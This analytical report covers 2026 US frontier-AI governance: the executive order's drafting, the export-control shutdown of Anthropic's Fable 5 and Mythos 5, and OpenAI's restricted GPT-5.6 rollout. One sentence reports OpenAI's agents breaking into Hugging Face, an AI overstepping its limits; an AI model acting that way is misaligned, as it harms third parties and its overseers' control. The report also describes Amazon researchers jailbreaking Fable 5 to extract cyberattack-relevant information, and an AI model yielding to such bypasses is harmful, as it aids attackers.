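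Trump's stated reason matches what Sacks reportedly told him, but this is weak evidence that Sacks influenced him. The administration had regularly raised concerns about stifling innovation, and the first paragraph of the draft order included them. A general dislike of regulation does not explain the timing, however, because the White House had sent out invitations the day before. Either something changed Trump's mind overnight or he had not looked closely at the order until then.

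Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several leading chief executives could not come at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send less senior people instead. The chief executives' absence could explain why the White House postponed the ceremony, but not why Trump criticised the order's contents.

Some people in the industry also disputed the Treasury's role. The draft put it in charge of finding and fixing software flaws, work that usually falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and to CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One tech industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in the area. The source also said it was unclear whether companies could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

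The callers did not speak for the whole industry. OpenAI supported the outline of the order, and its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to work with the government on safe deployment. Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated its support. Several other AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days ahead (WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*).

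### How the order came back

After the cancellation, Wiles took charge of a group, including Bessent and Cairncross, that wanted to revive the order. Sacks opposed them. Bessent had been meeting Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI leaders to look for a way forward, according to WIRED. One official said settling the infighting would matter only "if it gets Trump to yes."

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that models were growing more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles, Bessent and others met at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night after concluding that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning,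 and Trump signed the order that day.

Supporters of the order therefore also relied on informal access. The executives who urged the White House to revive it left no more of a public record than those who urged Trump to drop it.

### The two texts compared

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full May draft, which it had received from a source. Cai's *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (2026) reports that Politico had also obtained a copy, and the Post had seen one. The signed text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

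| Clause | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own cyber defences | Agencies get 30 or 60 days to act; Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Same |
| Who designs the tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting White House officials and the director of NIST | Same, except that they consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
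| Which models count as "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director decides, after a classified test of cyber capabilities | Same |
| Early government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Same |
| Licensing | The section authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Same, word for word |
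| Criminal enforcement | The attorney general prioritises cases of AI-enabled hacking | Same |
| Rights against the government | None created | Same |

The remaining differences are copy edits, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government." *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identified the same two notable changes: the shorter window and the mention of the commerce secretary.

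Many news reports described the window as 30 days before public release. Under the order, it ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and public release may come later. The window is also a maximum, and participation is voluntary. Even under the May draft, a developer could have offered the government two weeks or no time at all.

The cut from 90 days to 30 took very little legal power away from the government, but its practical effect could be larger. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full 30 days. They warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. If companies treat the maximum as the norm, an extra 60 days is a long time in this industry.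 Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases," according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

It is unclear who asked for the change involving Commerce. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had played little part in the drafting, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to models.

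Sacks also said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, but the disclaimer only prevents officials from reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Lutnick relied on one of those powers, export control, in his letter to Anthropic.

### How much the calls can have changed

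A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for the ban on reading the order as a licensing scheme. Of these, only the window differs between the two versions of the order. If Sacks won the others, he did so during drafting, before he called Trump on 21 May.

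The most important retreat also came earlier. On 6 May Hassett was talking about proof of safety before release, and by 19 May the plan was voluntary. Wiles's post is public evidence of how that happened, but most of the discussion was private.

The postponement moved the agencies' 60-day deadline for designing the framework from 20 July to 1 August. Possible talks with China about a similar arrangement also had to wait until the administration settled its own policy. The delay was only twelve days, but nobody knew on 21 May that it would be that short.

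The calls may also have helped shorten the window. Industry officials had asked for a shorter one, as had Sacks at his briefing, but the draft still allowed 90 days when the White House sent out invitations. If Trump had signed it that Thursday, the order would have allowed 90 days. The number changed within two weeks of the postponement. However, opponents would have had the same opportunity if the delay had been caused only by absent chief executives, so this does not prove that Sacks's call was decisive.

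Commentators drew opposite conclusions. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a battle but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the delay and the softer wording as further evidence of the "astonishing sway" that tech executives hold over the White House. Comparing the texts favours Cooksey on substance, but CSIS has a better case on timing, since a private objection on the day was enough to halt an order that several departments had spent weeks negotiating.

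On 26 May, when the order still seemed to have been abandoned, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day window had real drawbacks and that officials might use the choice of trusted partners to favor certain companies. Their main objection was that there was no reliable process for settling such disagreements. Without an order, they argued, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. The order's revival a week later resolved their concern about having no order, but it did less to address the lack of process, because the outcome again depended on a private meeting and on Trump's sense of what the industry would accept.

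The calls and meetings may also have produced an understanding that appears in neither text. Sacks wrote on 2 June that participants in the discussions had agreed that the order would cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities," such as Mythos, and not incremental versions of existing ones. The White House science office said publicly that the government was not overseeing all new models, which is consistent with his account. But the order contains no exemption for incremental versions and gives companies no right to enforce one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. A future director could read the order more broadly than Sacks does, even if no one amends it.

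## The shutdown of two Anthropic models after a call from Amazon's chief executive

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards were meant to block requests that could help a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. The export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off both models for all users worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

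Two people close to Anthropic said that officials knew the release was coming. One told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. The other said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

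### From a phone call to a shutdown

After the launch, Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and obtained information that could be useful in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take the matter to Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy described the jailbreak but stressed that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those of other developers.

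This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and other accounts differ. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised concerns about frontier models in general more than about Anthropic. He also quotes a WIRED reporter, who heard from a White House official that Jassy had called Bessent specifically about Fable 5. Another of the reporter's sources said Jassy had first tried to reach Amodei, who did not pick up. None of these accounts describes Jassy asking the government to take the models down.

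At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. They may have found problems of their own or heard about Amazon's.

On Friday Anthropic did not withdraw the models within the 90 minutes the government had given it, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Amodei told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

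### How one letter switched off a model worldwide

Lutnick sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which is addressed to a single company. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these letters privately, and the licence requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before a public restriction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

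The letter cited two powers. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models would reach such users.

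Anthropic then needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person," wherever that person was. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement also applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. On this reasoning, if Anthropic let a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco use Fable 5, it would be exporting the model to France.

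Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Many people also used Fable 5 indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the limits could cover internal tools and automated systems that send requests to the model, if a foreign employee uses them. Anthropic could comply immediately only by shutting out Americans too, and Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that he intended to shut them out.

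### The legal doubts

Lawyers disagreed most about whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown takes that bill as a sign that Commerce needs new authority from Congress to do what Lutnick did.

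According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce might reply that giving users access to a model releases its technology because they can copy it through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay objects that Commerce's own rules do not count potential access as a release. The rules also exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

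Another defence is that the model's answers might count as "technology" under the regulations if they help someone build hacking tools. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the term includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. He called the legal framework "facially plausible," but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

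The letter's scope was a separate problem, because the military intelligence regulation concerns users in listed countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave some factual basis for the risk but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on it. A defender of the letter could reply that foreign intelligence services can sign up through third countries, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade.

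In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing "is informed" letters in general, so his statement leaves open whether the emerging-technology provision required more.

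*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the broader case for the government. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

No court ruled on the shutdown. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. In thezvi's view, it would probably have won in court, but suing would have ended most of its chances of a political settlement.

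### Two accounts of the same Friday

Sacks gave the fullest statement of the administration's side in a post on X the next day, blaming Amodei for refusing to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort and that Bessent had warned Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. Anthropic gave its version through unnamed sources and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday.

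| Question | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| When did the government raise the problem? | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking the company to act | The first warning of a national security threat came with the 90-minute deadline |
| What evidence did it offer? | A trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak | Officials described the evidence only verbally, and the letter gave no specifics |
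| How serious was the jailbreak? | It could make a cyber weapon usable | It revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
| How did Anthropic respond? | With a "lack of seriousness," and a refusal to fix the problem or pull the model | It explained why the finding was narrow and did not justify a recall |

The two accounts of the timing can both be true only if officials spent the morning discussing the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat. The House members asked Lutnick when anyone in government had first contacted the company and through what channel, which a dated record of the calls would show.

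Anthropic has published more that outsiders can check on the technical question. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the controls did not keep that capability from China, where a domestic model already had it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

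Those results do not fully address the government's concern. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 had the capabilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards might have given someone access to capabilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers got answers only to requests within that margin. A better test, which thezvi proposes, would be whether the jailbreak helps people attack real software in ways that weaker models cannot.

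Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the company strengthened them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the company needed to satisfy CAISI. If the paraphrase is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

The officials have a better case on Anthropic's conduct. Within about two weeks, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. So a fix was possible, as Sacks had argued. Anthropic could hardly have built one in 90 minutes, but it could have taken Fable 5 down while it worked on the filter. Even thezvi, who considered the government's technical claim nonsense, thought Anthropic should have done that.

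### Amazon's several interests

Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May and which was preparing to go public. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so its own customers lost Fable 5. Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Claude, but sabotaging Anthropic would have been an expensive way to help them. A warning that hurts the company giving it deserves more credence than one from a pure rival.

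Amazon had other reasons to speak up. A cloud company that kept quiet about a known flaw in a model it sold would face blame if an attacker exploited it. Amazon also does business with the federal government and benefits from being helpful to officials. A source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If that is right, Jassy was partly answering a request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It stayed out of the later negotiations, and by the end of June it was working with Anthropic on a common standard for judging jailbreaks.

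Jassy's position mattered mainly because it affected who heard the warning. A security researcher without his contacts would have reported the flaw to Anthropic or perhaps to CAISI. Jassy could raise it in passing with the White House and speak to the Treasury secretary within hours. Thezvi suspects that the technical details were lost in a conversation between two non-specialists, but there is no public record of what either man said.

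At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler on Jassy's role. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." A call could have prompted that evaluation. Officials had only about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which left little time to test the claim independently.

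### The dispute over who had received Mythos

Some officials were worried about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. According to Herald Business, the company added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom from South Korea. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, but took several days to name them. During the delay, the administration began to review export controls. It later found that the list included a South Korean telecommunications company it suspected of ties to China.

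WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, though other companies in its parent group have large Chinese interests. It denied having ties to China. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked. WIRED reported that officials had not threatened export controls at that point, but the Post's account suggests they were already considering them. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched.

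A related but less well-supported claim is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this claim to one person. Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. According to thezvi, The Verge later reported that the story confused the shutdown with an incident from weeks earlier.

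The partner list explains two features of the letter better than Amazon's warning does. Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence, a natural worry when the list of foreign partners was growing. He also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. But officials may have included it because it was the same underlying model. The list also doesn't explain why they acted on 12 June, ten days after the expansion and one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Most likely, the list had made officials distrust Anthropic and look into export controls, and the warnings from Amazon and others gave them a reason to act immediately. Anthropic's months-long quarrel with the Pentagon may have made them quicker to act, though Sacks denied any connection.

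### The terms on which access returned

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting with them at the Commerce Department the next day, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction. If they are right, the dispute was resolved partly by changing who negotiated for Anthropic, which would have no bearing on the model's safety.

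On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The letter removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The foreign partners and everyone who had used Fable 5 remained cut off. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners the same day, at the government's request.

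Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition could cover almost anything, including a change in the government's assessment.

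Anthropic publicly promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. It had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration and the risk of officials switching its models off again could both obstruct its plans to sell shares.

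### Whether a formal procedure would have decided differently

In June 2026 the government had no published procedure for responding to a serious flaw in a released model. The voluntary framework, which deals with access before release, did not yet exist. Export controls were one of the few tools that could stop a model the same day.

A formal procedure might still have led to a temporary suspension of Fable 5. Regulators in other fields can act on incomplete evidence when waiting could be dangerous. On the Friday, nobody outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government could judge the report. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a transparent and fair process.

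An official who had to give written reasons would have found the scope and length of the suspension harder to justify. The official would have needed to explain why a jailbreak of Fable 5 required cutting off Mythos 5, which about 200 firms had been using through Project Glasswing to protect their software. Anthropic's foreign researchers had also lost a tool they might have needed to fix the problem. The official would also have needed to say what Anthropic must do to end the suspension. The House members asked Lutnick this six days after the shutdown, along with who in the administration would decide.

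Clear criteria could have changed the result. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on added capability, because other models could produce the same results. However, Anthropic drew up the criteria after the dispute, and a government might reasonably give more weight to the capabilities that a failed safeguard was protecting. Still, either side could have run the comparison with other models within days, and a published standard would have required it before the restrictions continued into a third week.

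Speed is the main argument for the way Commerce acted. A spokesman said the department had addressed the risk "in just two weeks," and formal proceedings often take far longer. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." But a procedure can allow an emergency order and still require a prompt review afterwards. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government.

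At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a framework that is supposed to be voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

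## Unpublished review rules, approved customers and the government's testing centre

OpenAI was the next company with a frontier model to release. By late June 2026 it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer.

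### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

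Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's harsher version, Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against releasing it publicly without prior approval. The two versions may describe the same conversation, but no public record exists to check them against.

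In a memo to staff on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on Friday 26 June.

According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI said that in the approval process it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, used milder words than Altman's memo. It referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," which could mean that OpenAI had only notified officials. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said which official made the final decision on a name, or what would have disqualified a company.

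The only reason given for the limits came from an anonymous source, who told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support this. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the top version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI reported that Sol fell short of the "critical" level for cyber risk in the company's internal safety policy. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

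The limits also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, an earlier model, which makes the restriction look excessive. But OpenAI also reported strong improvements in cyber capabilities for all three versions, so officials may have had a reason to include the cheaper two. A published threshold would have shown whether Terra was above it.

### Whether OpenAI had a choice

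OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default," because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It called the limits a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Altman began a post on X with "Bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

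David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also objected. He wrote that the country would deviate "at our peril" from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Two weeks before, he had defended the controls on Anthropic, blaming the company's conduct.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The company launched the model publicly that Thursday, 13 days after the limited release.

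A White House official rejected the phrase "green light." "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official cited the 2 June order, which rules out reading its framework as a licensing scheme, and called all testing and meetings voluntary.

This is legally correct. OpenAI received a request, and no public document shows that anyone gave it an order. But the official's account of who decided is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo and post, in which he attributed both the limits and the approval of customers to the government. OpenAI had also just seen Commerce shut off a competitor's models with one letter, and it would have known when it considered the request that Lutnick could send it a similar one.

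Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime," Roytburg and Nolan reported. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime that had existed since Mythos, without consistent rules or public transparency. Both men had a practical problem in mind. A developer that is refused a licence can usually find out why and appeal, but OpenAI had no formal refusal to appeal against.

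OpenAI faced the limits despite Altman's contacts with officials. He had visited the White House in early June, appeared with Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June and spoken to Lutnick a week later. OpenAI was treated more gently than Anthropic, which received a legal order and had to cut off existing users of Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Good relations may explain some of the difference, but OpenAI also agreed to what officials asked and had no users to cut off because it had not yet launched its model.

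### Who chooses the trusted partners

Until June, developers chose which outside organisations could use their most powerful cyber models early. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. The 2 June order provided for developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government" in selecting trusted partners, which gave officials a role in the choice but did not define that role.

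On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had gone further and was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of them linked the change to Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched that week. Gold Eagle is officially a clearinghouse in which the government and companies deal with software flaws. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's source said it would also create a central government body with authority to decide which partners get new models.

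The White House told CNBC that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. This does not quite contradict the sources, who were talking about which customers get a model first, while the official was talking about whether a company may release it. The official's statement could be true even if the government approved every name on a partner list.

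The government's role in June is better documented than its role afterwards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, so the government had settled that list in writing. Altman's memo describes customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6. The claim that Gold Eagle would make this permanent rests on one anonymous source.

Officials can reasonably ask for a say in who is on the list, because an intelligence agency may know about a prospective partner's links to a foreign government when the developer does not. The administration suspected SK Telecom of such links, which the company disputed. Officials might be unable to share such information with the company they exclude.

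But a place on the list is also commercially valuable. A partner can find and fix flaws in its software before attackers get the same tool, and it can start using a better model before its competitors do. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration. A company that cannot look up the criteria has a strong incentive to find an official it can ask. Large companies with Washington offices can do this more easily than a regional hospital group or a small software firm.

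Foreign governments had the same problem. The European Union sent a delegation to the United States to arrange a technology dialogue that it expected to cover frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process, so that countries could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed." *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

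How much these lists protect anyone depends partly on which models are available elsewhere. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 was as good at cyberattacks as those models. If it was, an American partner list would mainly have delayed access for American allies and smaller US firms.

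### What is known of the August framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements with a repeatable process. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials went through it with invited companies at the White House.

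Attendees seem to have left with different impressions. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) described the text as a draft and reported that attendees had discussed a further event. Her sources said several smaller companies attended alongside Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) cited a source who said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework itself.

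The table compares what the signed order provides with what people familiar with the August discussions told reporters. Most of the right-hand column comes from Nolan, who drew on her own source and on other news reports.

| Question | Signed order | Reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those the NSA's director designates, using a classified test of cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk; neither condition is clearly defined |
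| When does the government get a model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who reviews it? | Several agencies design the process | A mix of administration officials, with no single agency in charge |
| How do officials protect it? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
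| Who are the trusted partners? | Developer and government choose together | Not disclosed |

If officials ask for a nearly finished model, their test results will apply to what the public will use. But a developer has little time to change a model 30 days before launch, and officials would learn nothing about the months in which the company's own staff had been using it. That period can be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Nolan notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible.

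The reported limits on employees' access might address this problem. Nolan reads them as restricting the developer's own staff while the government evaluates the model. But the order asks for safeguards against insider risk when the government holds a model, so the limits may instead apply to government employees. Only the text of the framework could settle which reading is right, and the difference matters a great deal to a developer because its engineers might be using the new model every day to write code.

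### Who was left out

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Two people who attended the 4 August meeting reportedly said that administration advisers had told companies the government would not put such models through the voluntary tests for now. This leaves a large gap in a safety procedure. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release is the last one available.

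The exclusion has practical explanations. The open-weight models that worry US officials most come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. Testing only American open models would burden American developers without covering the Chinese models. The administration had also supported open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

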